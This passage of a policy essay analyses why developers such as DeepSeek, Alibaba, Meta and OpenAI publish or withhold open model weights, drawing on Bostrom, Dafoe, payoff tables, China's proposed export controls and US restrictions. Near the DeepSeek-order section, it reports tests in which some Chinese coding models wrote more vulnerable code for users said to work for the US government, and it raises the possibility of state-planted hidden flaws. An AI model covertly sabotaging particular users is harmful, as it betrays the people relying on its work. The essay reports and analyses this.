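Publication can also shrink the leader's lead. In the public case, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by *e*. With full enmity, a team that is 0.6 ahead takes a 40 percent risk of disaster. If it published its work and its lead fell to 0.2, it would take an 80 percent risk, and its chance of success would fall from 60 to 20 percent. A leader in this model would therefore keep its work secret. However, the model describes a single race that only one team can win. A company that comes second in AI can still find customers, and customers are one reason to publish.

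### What openness does to the race

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considers how openness would change a race to build AI that surpasses people. By openness he mostly means releasing source code promptly and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing capacity and data, so more of them will be close to the frontier. Publishing weights should have a similar effect.

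In a close race, the leader can lose its lead by being careful. Suppose an advanced system needs six months of safety work after it is otherwise finished. A developer with a year's lead could do that work and still be first, but one with a month's lead would fall behind a less careful rival if it did the same. The same problem arises if a safe system runs a hundred times more slowly than an unsafe one. Bostrom expects that if many developers are near the frontier, at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

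Openness has advantages too. It makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, and it lets outsiders look for safety problems that the developer's own staff have reasons to overlook. Bostrom thinks more openness would probably do good in the near term. He is more worried about its effects in the final stages of a race, mainly because the leader could no longer pause without risking its lead.

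He also describes several reasons why a company might share its work without concern for the public good. Researchers want to publish because it builds their reputations, so a company that lets them publish can hire better people. A software firm may give a program away and sell support for it. A company that publishes an idea may still profit from it for a while, because competitors need time to understand and apply it. This last reason is much weaker for weights than for ideas, since a competitor can start using downloaded weights within hours.

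Bostrom points out that a project could start open, while openness does it little harm, and close later, when the race becomes critical. A project that can close whenever it likes has not committed to sharing, so its early openness is poor evidence about what it will do when its models are among the best in the world.

### Why a follower would publish

A state that publishes a model also gives it to its rival. This is a serious loss for the leader in a race, but a follower loses less because the leader already has a better model. A follower may also struggle to sell a second-best model, and giving it away can attract users who would never have paid for it.

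The law professor Chinmayi Sharma told GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) that a company that publishes its weights benefits from an ecosystem it didn't have to build alone, which is particularly useful when it is trying to "catch or displace an incumbent". Outside developers fix faults, write supporting software and find ways to run the model more cheaply. American export controls make this help more valuable to Chinese companies, which have fewer and less powerful chips. Their government may gain influence as foreign companies build on Chinese models.

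The following table illustrates these effects with invented numbers for a leader and a follower that is 12 months behind. The leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower keeps its weights private | Follower publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Leader keeps its weights private | 8, 2 | 7, 4 |
| Leader publishes | 3, 4 | 2, 5 |

The leader loses 5 points by publishing its weights, whatever the follower does, because it gives up sales and lets others catch up. The follower gains 2 points by publishing if the leader's weights are private, but only 1 if they are public, because fewer people then want its weaker model. Each side's better choice is the same whatever the other does, so the leader keeps its weights private and the follower publishes.

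On these assumptions, a race between states does produce open-weight models, because being behind gives the follower a reason to publish. This reason differs from the one in the usual argument, since it would also apply if the follower's rival were a company in its own country. Rivalry between states can strengthen the incentive through export controls or a government's wish for influence abroad.

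### What happens as the follower catches up

The follower's 2-point gain from publishing is the difference between a benefit and a cost. Say that users and outside improvements are worth 5 points to it, while lost sales and help to rivals cost it 3. The cost should rise as the follower catches up, because more customers would pay for its model and rivals could learn more from it. If the follower is *g* months behind and the cost is 9 − *g*/2, its net gain from publishing is

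5 − (9 − *g*/2) = *g*/2 − 4.

| Months behind | Benefit of publishing | Cost of publishing | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| 0 | 5 | 9 | −4 |

The follower publishes its model weights while it is more than eight months behind and stops when it gets closer. The eight-month figure applies only to this example, but the general prediction is that a follower stays open while it is behind and becomes less open as it catches up. It would then keep its newest models closed, or release them later and with more restrictions.

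This prediction holds only if the sales lost by publishing grow faster than the benefits as models improve. A better model also attracts more users and more outside help, and if these grew as fast as the lost sales, the follower would have no reason to stop publishing its weights. Some companies lose little by publishing, such as chipmakers, or developers with a licence like Kimi K3's that lets them charge large hosts. A government that values foreign influence could also pay a company to keep publishing.

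Competition among followers can also keep models open. If two followers have equally good models and one publishes its weights, the other can no longer charge much for the same quality, so it has little to lose by publishing too. If both kept their weights private, both could sell access. Openness may therefore last a long time because each follower expects the others to publish, and then end quickly when a few stop.

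If the prediction is right, the inevitability claim is weakest for models close to the best closed ones, which matter most to the argument. A developer has a strong reason to publish its model's weights when the model is far behind the frontier, but that reason weakens as the model catches up. If the developers just behind the frontier stopped publishing their weights, those further behind might continue. The public would still get new open-weight models, but they would lag further behind the best closed ones.

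A government may also want secrecy sooner than its companies do, because publishing a model good enough to help a rival's armed forces harms the state without costing the developer money. The Wire China (2026) reported in July, just after the launch of Kimi K3, that the emphasis on open weights had so far suited both Beijing and China's AI industry but that limits might now be necessary. That fits the prediction, though the later actions of companies and officials will be a better test than commentators' expectations.

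### Dafoe on technological determinism

The follower example is about one developer's decision. Allan Dafoe, who developed the model of software flaws with Garfinkel, has a broader theory of why societies end up with the technologies they have. He explained it in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, while he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

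Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and shapes society. Some of its defenders in the 1960s to 1980s wrote as if technology had a will. Later scholars, known as social constructivists, studied how people developed particular inventions, such as the bicycle, and found competing visions, dead ends and choices that could have gone differently. Dafoe thinks these studies cannot explain long trends, such as the steady rise in transistors per chip or the growing complexity of societies over thousands of years. Good intentions cannot explain them either, because some of the trends made many people worse off. The adoption of farming, for example, probably damaged the average person's health.

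Dafoe's own explanation is that military and economic competition forces groups to adopt new technologies. This is his reply to critics of determinism, who say that a technology creates an option but doesn't force anyone to take it. Many groups may ignore a new technology, but if one group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger, the others must either adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Over time, the technologies that give their users an advantage spread, whether or not most people wanted them.

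This process only works if at least one group adopts the technology and gains an advantage over groups that don't. The groups also have to compete closely enough that those who refuse lose something. A country that is isolated or protected by an alliance can hold out for longer. The process also needs time, because competition may decide over several decades which technologies dominate but leave much to chance and choice in any given year.

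Building and using capable AI could well meet these conditions. If one army plans faster with AI or one country's firms produce more with it, others will feel pressure to do the same. Publishing weights meets the conditions only in part. A state that publishes a model shares its direct advantages with rivals, so the state comes out ahead only if the users, improvements and influence it gains are worth more than what it gave away. That may be true for a follower, but competition gives a leader reason to keep its weights secret. If competition generally selected for openness, closed developers should be losing resources to open ones, yet closed models still earned far more in Nagle and Yue's study.

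Open models might also last through what Dafoe calls technological momentum, in which past investment keeps a system going. His example is American cities, which were built around cars and are now hard to make walkable. If enough companies build their products on open weights, developers may find it hard to stop releasing them, even after the original reason for doing so has gone. But Dafoe suspects that many claims of this kind overstate how much past choices constrain people, and software is much easier to replace than a city.

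Some critics object that talk of inevitable AI discourages citizens from imagining alternatives. Dafoe answers that people who want to change events need to know where competition will work against them, so that they can focus on changes that will last. He still thinks choices matter. In the same interview, he says that a great deal depends on the ideas and character of a few people in crises and other pivotal moments, and gives this as a reason for advising the leaders of an AI company from the inside.

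## Why have American and Chinese developers released or withheld their weights?

The United States and China competed over AI throughout 2025 and 2026, but developers within each country made different choices about releasing weights. DeepSeek released the weights of every flagship model, Meta and Alibaba alternated between releasing and withholding theirs, and OpenAI released the weights of two language models and kept the rest closed. This competition cannot explain the differences by itself. It helps to look at each developer's stated reasons, how it makes money and, where it switched course, what had changed.

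RedMonk, a firm that studies software developers, calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model". Its essay *How to Think About Open Weight Models* quotes Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, on open models: "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." The essay describes how other companies can afford to. Nvidia and IBM sell chips or services that people need in order to use a model. Google and Meta have large advertising profits. Start-ups spend investors' money, and Chinese ones also benefit from state support, including a national AI investment fund of 8 billion dollars.

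### DeepSeek's founder on openness

DeepSeek's releases are the hardest to explain by commercial motives. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had already built a successful hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for DeepSeek's early work. In a 2024 interview, translated by the newsletter ChinaTalk in *Deepseek*, a journalist asked Liang what would protect the company if it gave its inventions away. He answered that secrecy holds competitors back only for a while and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff and what they had learned. He said the company lost nothing by publishing, and that researchers are proud when others build on their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and promised that DeepSeek would not switch to closed models.

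These motives are partly practical, since respect helps with recruitment. Liang also wanted Chinese companies to contribute original research instead of copying American work, but he did not present publishing as a way to beat the United States.

DeepSeek has since found a way to earn money from models that anyone can copy. Liang told investors that most of the company's revenue came from businesses and would reach hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which cites meeting minutes leaked that July. DeepSeek's licence lets businesses run the weights without paying, so ChinaTalk infers that these customers are buying access to DeepSeek's own servers. In February 2025, DeepSeek estimated that such access could bring in $562,027 a day, a profit of 545 percent over the cost of running the models. That estimate assumed that every user paid the full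 price for R1, and not all did. Still, many customers would evidently rather pay DeepSeek than buy chips and hire engineers to run the models themselves.

The Chinese state now has a stake in DeepSeek too, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), which says that investors value the company as a national champion that the government will support. Liang told the investors that the government "won't give [them] a cent" if DeepSeek fails, though ChinaTalk doubts he meant this literally. State support may help DeepSeek keep publishing, but it can't be the original reason for doing so, because Liang made his promise while High-Flyer was still paying for everything.

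### Scarce chips and foreign customers

Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the American ban on selling advanced chips to China, not a lack of money. A shortage of chips gives a developer a reason to publish its weights, because other companies can then run the model for users, which frees the developer's own chips to train the next one. If a developer has 10,000 chips and needs 6,000 to serve its customers, it has 4,000 left for training. If outside hosts take over half of those customers, it has 7,000.

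*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) lists this among the likely reasons for Chinese releases. The developer loses the revenue from customers who leave, unless its licence entitles it to a share. Kimi K3's licence lets Moonshot negotiate one, so the company can earn money from American data centres' use of chips that export rules would stop it from buying.

The chip shortage is serious, but Chinese developers can still get some advanced chips. Engineers told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones. They also said that Chinese developers still trained their leading models mostly on advanced Nvidia hardware, which they accessed through partners abroad. Liang told investors that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its newest chips. He said that DeepSeek could also get "some noncompliant chips" and was buying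 from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese supplier.

Chinese developers also need foreign customers, because they earn little at home from models that write text, partly due to price competition. In May 2024 DeepSeek offered a model at about 1 yuan per million tokens, a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, lowered the price of a basic model five days later, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent then cut their prices too. A developer that can charge so little for access loses little revenue by publishing its weights. Baidu, whose chief executive had long defended closed models, released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, five months after R1.

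Publishing weights helps an unfamiliar company win trust abroad. A German bank may refuse to send customers' records to a server in China but be willing to run a Chinese model on its own machines. Publishing also attracts attention. Justin Wong, an engineer at Moonshot, wrote in a personal post in July 2025 that the company's K2 model would have received far less attention as a closed service. He added that outsiders had adapted K2 to run on Apple computers within a day, which Moonshot's small team could not have done. He also thought publishing forced the company to build a better model, since it could no longer hide faults behind other software. In the framework it wrote with Concordia AI, Z.ai defended openness as a way to spread the ability to build and profit from AI. Neither company presented its releases as a way to defeat the United States.

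The rivalry still affects Chinese developers through export controls, which make chips scarcer and so make it more useful to have other companies host their models. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* adds that published models can be distributed abroad without an export licence. But Chinese developers would have had reasons to publish even without the controls. Mistral faced no such controls, and it also built its reputation by publishing weights when it was small and behind the leaders.

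### Xi Jinping's speech and the World AI Cooperation Organization

On July 17, 2026, the day after Moonshot launched K3, the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *Full text* (Xi, 2026), the official English translation of his speech, sets out four principles: openness, security and control, respect for different cultures, and international cooperation on governance. On openness, he called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". On security and control, he asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Near the end of the speech, he again raised the subject of control and called for better measures against "loss of control".

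Specialists disagree about how firmly the speech commits China to open weights. Kristy Loke, a contributor to Graylin and colleagues' report, sees openness as a long-term strategy that runs through all four principles, though she thinks it could take forms other than published weights. Webster sees a tension that Beijing has not resolved. He traces the wording about open source to a 2017 government plan that predates modern language models, and points out that Chinese law has long given development and security equal emphasis. He also argues that officials could have stopped the release of K3, so they must have considered its risks acceptable. They might decide differently about a more capable model.

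Webster's reading fits the speech better, since Xi never mentioned model weights or said which principle should prevail in a conflict. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments, Rebecca Arcesati identifies the speech as Xi's first known reference to losing control of AI in particular. Kendra Schaefer expects stricter testing before release but thinks China is not ready to abandon openness.

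The day before the speech, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Serbia joined, but no major Western democracy did. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars over five years. He also announced AI cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

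Schaefer thinks China hopes to use WAICO to get developing countries to adopt Chinese technology, and that the popularity of Chinese open models offers a rare chance to make other countries depend on that technology. Beijing therefore has a strategic reason to favour releasing weights even when the company that releases them earns nothing from it. Homeland Security Newswire cautions that an organisation that can spread Chinese models could also ration access to them.

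It is less clear that this strategy determines what companies do. The heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin and colleagues that the government had not pressed them to close their models, and described openness mainly as a commercial matter. Executives might not tell foreign visitors about official pressure, but DeepSeek and Alibaba were already publishing weights well before Xi's speech, and Alibaba withheld its next flagship four months after the speech.

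### Alibaba keeps its flagship

Alibaba became the world's most popular publisher of open weights while keeping some of its best models closed. In September 2025 it launched Qwen3-Max, which has over a trillion parameters, only as an online service (The Decoder, *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date*). In the spring of 2026 it released three more closed models within three days. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that the company said it would keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes".

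Alibaba then partly reversed this policy with Qwen3.8-Max. RedMonk reports that Alibaba published a 27-billion-parameter version under a standard open-source licence and the full 2.4-trillion-parameter model under a licence that limits commercial use. On November 16, 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which is just as large, and withheld its weights.

Alibaba gave little explanation. In its press release, the company promised smaller open-weight models "soon", according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026), but gave no names, sizes or dates. Earlier in the year, Chinese laboratory heads had told Graylin and colleagues that Alibaba had decided to close some models for business reasons, not technical or political ones.

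Alibaba has business reasons to release small models and withhold its flagship. Eddie Wu, its chief executive, has argued that developers who run small Qwen models on their own computers also need cloud computing for larger jobs. Small free models can therefore bring customers to Alibaba's cloud, and a flagship available only there gives them a reason to stay. Alibaba wants its cloud business to bring in 100 billion dollars within five years, which would require growth of over 40 percent a year.

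By keeping the weights of Qwen4-Max, Alibaba ensures that no other host can offer the model for less and that the work goes to its own cloud. It is not using this control to charge unusually high prices. Sending the model a million tokens and receiving 100,000 costs $1.95, less than half the cost of the same job on the open-weight K3 at Moonshot's rates.

Security may also have influenced Alibaba's decision. Shortly before the launch, China's commerce ministry proposed export limits that could cover leading models, and Ding and Anderson describe the decision alongside that proposal. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that Alibaba also strengthened the model's security. But the company had withheld Qwen3-Max about a year before the ministry published its draft, so the proposal cannot explain why the practice began. Publishing only the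 smaller models would make sense whether Alibaba was protecting its cloud revenue or worried about hackers, so it is hard to tell how much each concern mattered.

Qwen4-Max is also closer to the frontier than most models Alibaba has published. In Alibaba's own tests, it scored 75.7 on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, just ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol at 75.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2. According to TecAdmin, nobody has independently verified these results.

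### Meta's changes of course

In his 2024 essay on Llama, Mark Zuckerberg responded to people who wanted American companies to close their models so that China couldn't use them. He argued that this would not work and would put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage.

Meta became less open after that. Llama 4 was poorly received in 2025, and the company never released the weights of Behemoth, the largest model in the series. It formed an expensive new team to catch up with its rivals, and in July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced. When the team's first model, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026, Meta kept it closed and described it as "not suitable for open sourcing", according to RedMonk.

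In August Meta introduced Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters that can run on a laptop. Meta distilled it from a newer version of Muse Spark. Zuckerberg published another essay at the same time, and competition with China was now one of his main arguments. He warned that restrictions on open models would give Chinese developers an advantage, according to Financial Express' *Meta launches AI model that runs on your PC*. He also asked Washington to loosen its policies on training data and distillation, which would reduce Meta's own costs. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* quotes his objection to the idea that "an extreme concentration of power" is the only safe path for AI.

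Meta released a much larger model, the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open, on October 15 and called it the most capable American open-weight model so far. Three days earlier, Meta had announced two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, which it claimed could rival the best versions of ChatGPT and Claude (ETV Bharat, *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition*, 2026). Muse Spark Open was well short of that standard, scoring 39 on Artificial Analysis' index, behind the Chinese open models GLM 5.5 and Kimi K3 (Mousicos, *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, and Challenges China*, 2026).

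Meta was competing with Chinese developers both in April, when it withheld Muse Spark's weights, and in October, when it released the weights of a version of it. By October, Meta had a better model to keep for itself, so it had less to lose by publishing the older line. K3 had also appeared since April and increased the political demand for an American alternative. Both changes probably made release more attractive, but it is unclear from their timing which mattered more.

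Because Meta has advertising income, it can also publish its weights to weaken competitors that depend on selling access to their models. But it planned to spend as much as $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and investors may expect some of its models to earn money directly.

### The AI Action Plan, OpenAI and Nvidia

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains the clearest official American statement of the race argument. The administration wrote that open models could become global standards in business and research and therefore had "geostrategic value". It wanted the United States to have leading open models "founded on American values". But it let developers decide about each release, and offered help mainly by improving access to computing capacity for start-ups and researchers.

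OpenAI released gpt-oss less than two weeks later and said that broad access to American-made open models would help spread democratic AI. OpenAI had already announced in March that an open-weight model was coming, so the plan did not prompt the release. DeepSeek's success is a more likely influence. In January 2025, days after R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he thought the company had been on the wrong side of history over open models.

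OpenAI also stood to win customers among businesses that cannot send their data to an outside provider. Without an open model, it had nothing to offer them. It gave up little by releasing gpt-oss, since it launched the stronger GPT-5 as a closed model two days later. Google similarly keeps Gemini closed and distils its small open Gemma models from it. RedMonk believes Google develops models partly to bring business to its cloud.

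Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models to help sell chips, in RedMonk's view, and can pay for them out of its hardware profits. The July 2026 letter that Nvidia signed invoked American leadership, which also serves the company's commercial interests. At the Shanghai conference, Chinese chipmakers advertised their machines as ready to run models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. If the world's most popular open models ran best on Huawei's chips, Nvidia could lose customers outside China as well.

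### Do followers publish and leaders withhold?

In the previous section's example, the follower published its weights while it was well behind and withheld them as it caught up. The table compares that prediction with the main cases. Its last column gives each developer's likely commercial interest, whether or not the developer has acknowledged it.

| Developer and model | Decision | Position at the time | Stated reason | Likely commercial interest |
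|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, R1 and later models | Released | Behind the best closed models | Research culture, respect, a strong technical community | Sales of access, recruitment |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | Released after 11 days, with conditions for large hosts | Close behind | For the earlier K2: attention and outside help | Foreign customers, a share of hosts' revenue |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | Released in stages | Behind | Spreading the benefits of AI | Foreign customers |
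| Alibaba, Qwen3.8-Max | Released, with commercial limits on the full model | Behind | Not clear | Attracting developers to its cloud |
| Alibaba, Qwen4-Max | Withheld | Level with the leaders in its own tests | None in the press release | Cloud sales |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Released | Close behind | Independence from rivals, wide access | Protecting its advertising business |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Withheld in April 2026 | Catching up | "Not suitable for open sourcing" | Earning back its investment |
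| Meta, Muse Spark Open | Released in October 2026 | Behind Meta's new closed models and K3 | Competition with China, wide access | Weakening rivals that sell access |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Released | Behind OpenAI's best | Wide access, democratic values | Customers who need their own copy |
| Nvidia, Nemotron | Released | Behind | American leadership, wide access | Chip sales |
| Anthropic, Claude | Withheld | At the frontier | Danger of misuse | Sales of access |

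The prediction is most accurate for models from the same company. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba have all published weaker models while keeping a stronger one closed. It is also fairly accurate between companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept every recent flagship closed, and the developers that publish theirs have mostly been catching up.

Muse Spark is the clearest exception. Meta was behind in April 2026 but still withheld the model's weights, perhaps because it hoped to sell access or doubted that the model was safe to release. Alibaba is a partial exception, since it withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max and then published those of the more capable Qwen3.8-Max. Its licence for the full model limited commercial use, so this was only a partial return to openness.

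Kimi K3 is harder to classify because its distance from the frontier depends on the test. Within a day of its launch, it took first place from Claude Fable 5 on a popular ranking of website-building ability, The Wire China reported. On Artificial Analysis' index, it was comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but behind the newest closed models, and RedMonk found it in tenth place on an index that tests practical tasks. Moonshot still published the weights, but on stricter terms than K2's, as one would expect from a follower that has more to lose by publishing but is not yet ready to stop.

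Chinese developers have not begun to wait longer before releasing weights, which was the other expected sign. RedMonk finds that they typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers often take a hundred days or more, if they publish at all. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, sees a general move towards stricter licences but notes that DeepSeek's have become more permissive. DeepSeek has not become less open as its models have improved, and commercial incentives alone do not explain this well. Liang's convictions may matter more. If so, the supply of strong open models depends partly on one founder staying in charge and keeping his promise.

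## Can governments restrict open-weight models?

Liang Wenfeng can keep his promise to publish DeepSeek's models only as long as the Chinese government allows it and the company can get enough chips. A government that wants to limit open-weight models can act when developers train a model, copy abilities from a closed model by distillation, or publish the weights, and when other people use them. Publishing the weights changes what each measure can achieve.

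| Point of control | What a government can do beforehand | What it can still do once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Limit a developer's access to chips and data centres | Delay the next model, but not take back this one |
| Distillation | Help closed developers detect and block it | Protect newer closed models, but not remove abilities a rival has already copied |
| Publication | Require tests, a licence or a delay | Order websites to delete the files, though other copies will survive |
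| Use | Decide which models agencies and companies may run | Enforce the decision against organisations that fear a penalty |

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are one, because a developer needs more of them for every new model. Rules on use are the main way to affect a model that people already have. They work on a ministry, which will delete a forbidden model if the law tells it to, but not on a group like Vapor Panda.

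### China's Announcement No. 48

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48. It proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies that Chinese companies may not export or may export only with a licence. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any one of these thresholds:

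- Its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten for certain abilities at the time of export.

ChinaTalk (2026) found that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by October 20. The largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the limit. But four Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, had more than two trillion parameters.

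The first two thresholds give such different results because K3 and similar models use only part of the network for each token. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is six times the number of parameters in use per token, times the number of tokens in the training text. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so it would reach the first threshold only after training on

10^26 / (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 trillion tokens.

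If K3 used all of its 2.8 trillion parameters for every token, 6 trillion tokens would be enough. Counting total parameters therefore catches models that the other measure misses, but a developer could avoid this threshold by limiting its model to 1.9 trillion. Companies may soon want larger models, though. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

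The third threshold is much vaguer. The draft doesn't name a ranking organisation, and it counts popularity, safety and training efficiency as well as performance. ChinaTalk points out that a weaker model could qualify just because people use it a lot. A successor to DeepSeek's heavily used V4.1 Flash might need a licence for that reason alone.

The draft exempts AI technology that is already public, such as through an open-source release or an academic paper. The proposed controls therefore would not cover K3's published weights and would affect only the first publication of a new model. ChinaTalk notes that this gives companies with large models in development a reason to publish them before the rules become final.

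The ministry has also proposed easier licensing for new open releases, using a term Akin translates as "automatic authorization". A spokesperson promised to clear releases immediately once a company files its paperwork, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said it was unclear what this would mean in practice.

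It could make the difference between a formality and a serious obstacle. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) describes the ordinary procedure, in which local officials have 30 business days to decide whether a company may start negotiating with a foreign buyer. After the two sign a contract, the ministry has another 15 business days to decide on the licence. Official review can therefore take up to nine weeks, while Chinese developers typically publish weights within two weeks of announcing a model. The procedure also suits open release badly, because a developer who publishes weights for anyone to download has no buyer to negotiate with and no contract to sign.

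#### What is already in force

The licensing rules are not final. The comment period ended on November 15, and on December 3 Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the announcement as a consultation draft.

One part of the announcement took effect at once. Since October 16, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives the licensing of model weights as an example in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The firm stresses that registering is different from obtaining a licence, and that companies can't yet treat the promised easier licensing as an exemption.

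The listed cases don't explicitly include publishing weights for everyone. But the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which according to ChinaTalk may refer to open release. A cautious developer with a two-trillion-parameter model would probably register before publishing it.

#### What the draft would encourage

A developer would not need a licence to let foreign customers use a restricted model through an app or API, but installing the model on infrastructure abroad would count as an export. Colville told the South China Morning Post that the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud companies. A developer could avoid the problem by selling access from its own servers in China and keeping the weights private. If open release does get automatic clearance, the developer could instead publish the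 weights and let foreign hosts download them. The draft could therefore encourage developers to keep weights private or to publish them, depending on how officials apply it.

China's commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. The draft includes controls aimed at misuse, such as a ban on exporting certain AI tools for writing malicious code. ChinaTalk says that in recent years Beijing has also used the export list to gain leverage over countries that depend on Chinese technology such as rare-earth processing. A licence requirement would serve both to prevent misuse and to gain leverage.

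The Chinese government has shown it will use such powers against companies. After Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore, Chinese regulators reviewed the deal and had it reversed. They could stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model in much the same way. This weakens the claim that open-weight models are inevitable, because most of the strongest ones come from companies that answer to one government. If that government decided a model was too dangerous or too valuable to give away, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba would all have to comply.

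### What Washington considered and what it did

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models instead of restricting them. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. The NTIA recommended that officials keep collecting evidence and be ready to act.

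The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 restricted exports of the weights of advanced closed models but did not cover published weights. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that the Trump administration decided not to enforce the rule, which companies would have had to follow from May 2025.

Kimi K3 revived interest in restrictions. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, based on reporting by Axios, lists options officials had been considering since 2025, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories, public security warnings, and an executive order making American companies liable for the Chinese models they host. A government committee had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which would have required American suppliers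 to obtain licences before selling to them. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

In early August, The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* cited a New York Times report that officials had discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with the makers of Chinese open models. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta objected, and the administration turned to making American models more competitive. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had put none of the Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation.

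#### The DeepSeek order

On October 19 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their computer systems and stop buying them. The order also covers other companies' services that use DeepSeek's models. Officials warned that using the models could send sensitive data to China, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026).

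This is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's online service, which runs on servers the company controls. It is a weaker reason to avoid a copy running on an agency's own computers, since DeepSeek doesn't receive what users type there. A ban on such copies makes more sense if the model itself is insecure. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen in which three out of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. It also acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a state planting a hidden flaw in a Chinese model, but a government may reasonably avoid these models without waiting for such evidence.

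The order has no direct effect on companies that don't work for the government. An analyst quoted in Global Times' *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* argues that it can't contain the spread of models that anyone can download. He is right that it can't stop downloads, but official disapproval can still influence firms. Dean W. Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted in the summer that Washington would create just enough legal uncertainty to make regulated businesses back away from Chinese models. He warned that going further could scare off the large cloud companies and send start-ups to "sketchier providers". Legal uncertainty might lead a bank to give up a Chinese model that no law forbids, but it wouldn't stop a fraudster from using one.

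### The overseas-compute rule

The Commerce Department took a stronger step to restrict training. American rules already restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to prevent this.

As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, a supplier of advanced American chips now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' combined computing power. The rule applies anywhere in the world and also covers companies from Macau and countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that share work count as one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing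 Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers computing used to train models for such companies, so they can't avoid it by hiring a foreign firm to do the training.

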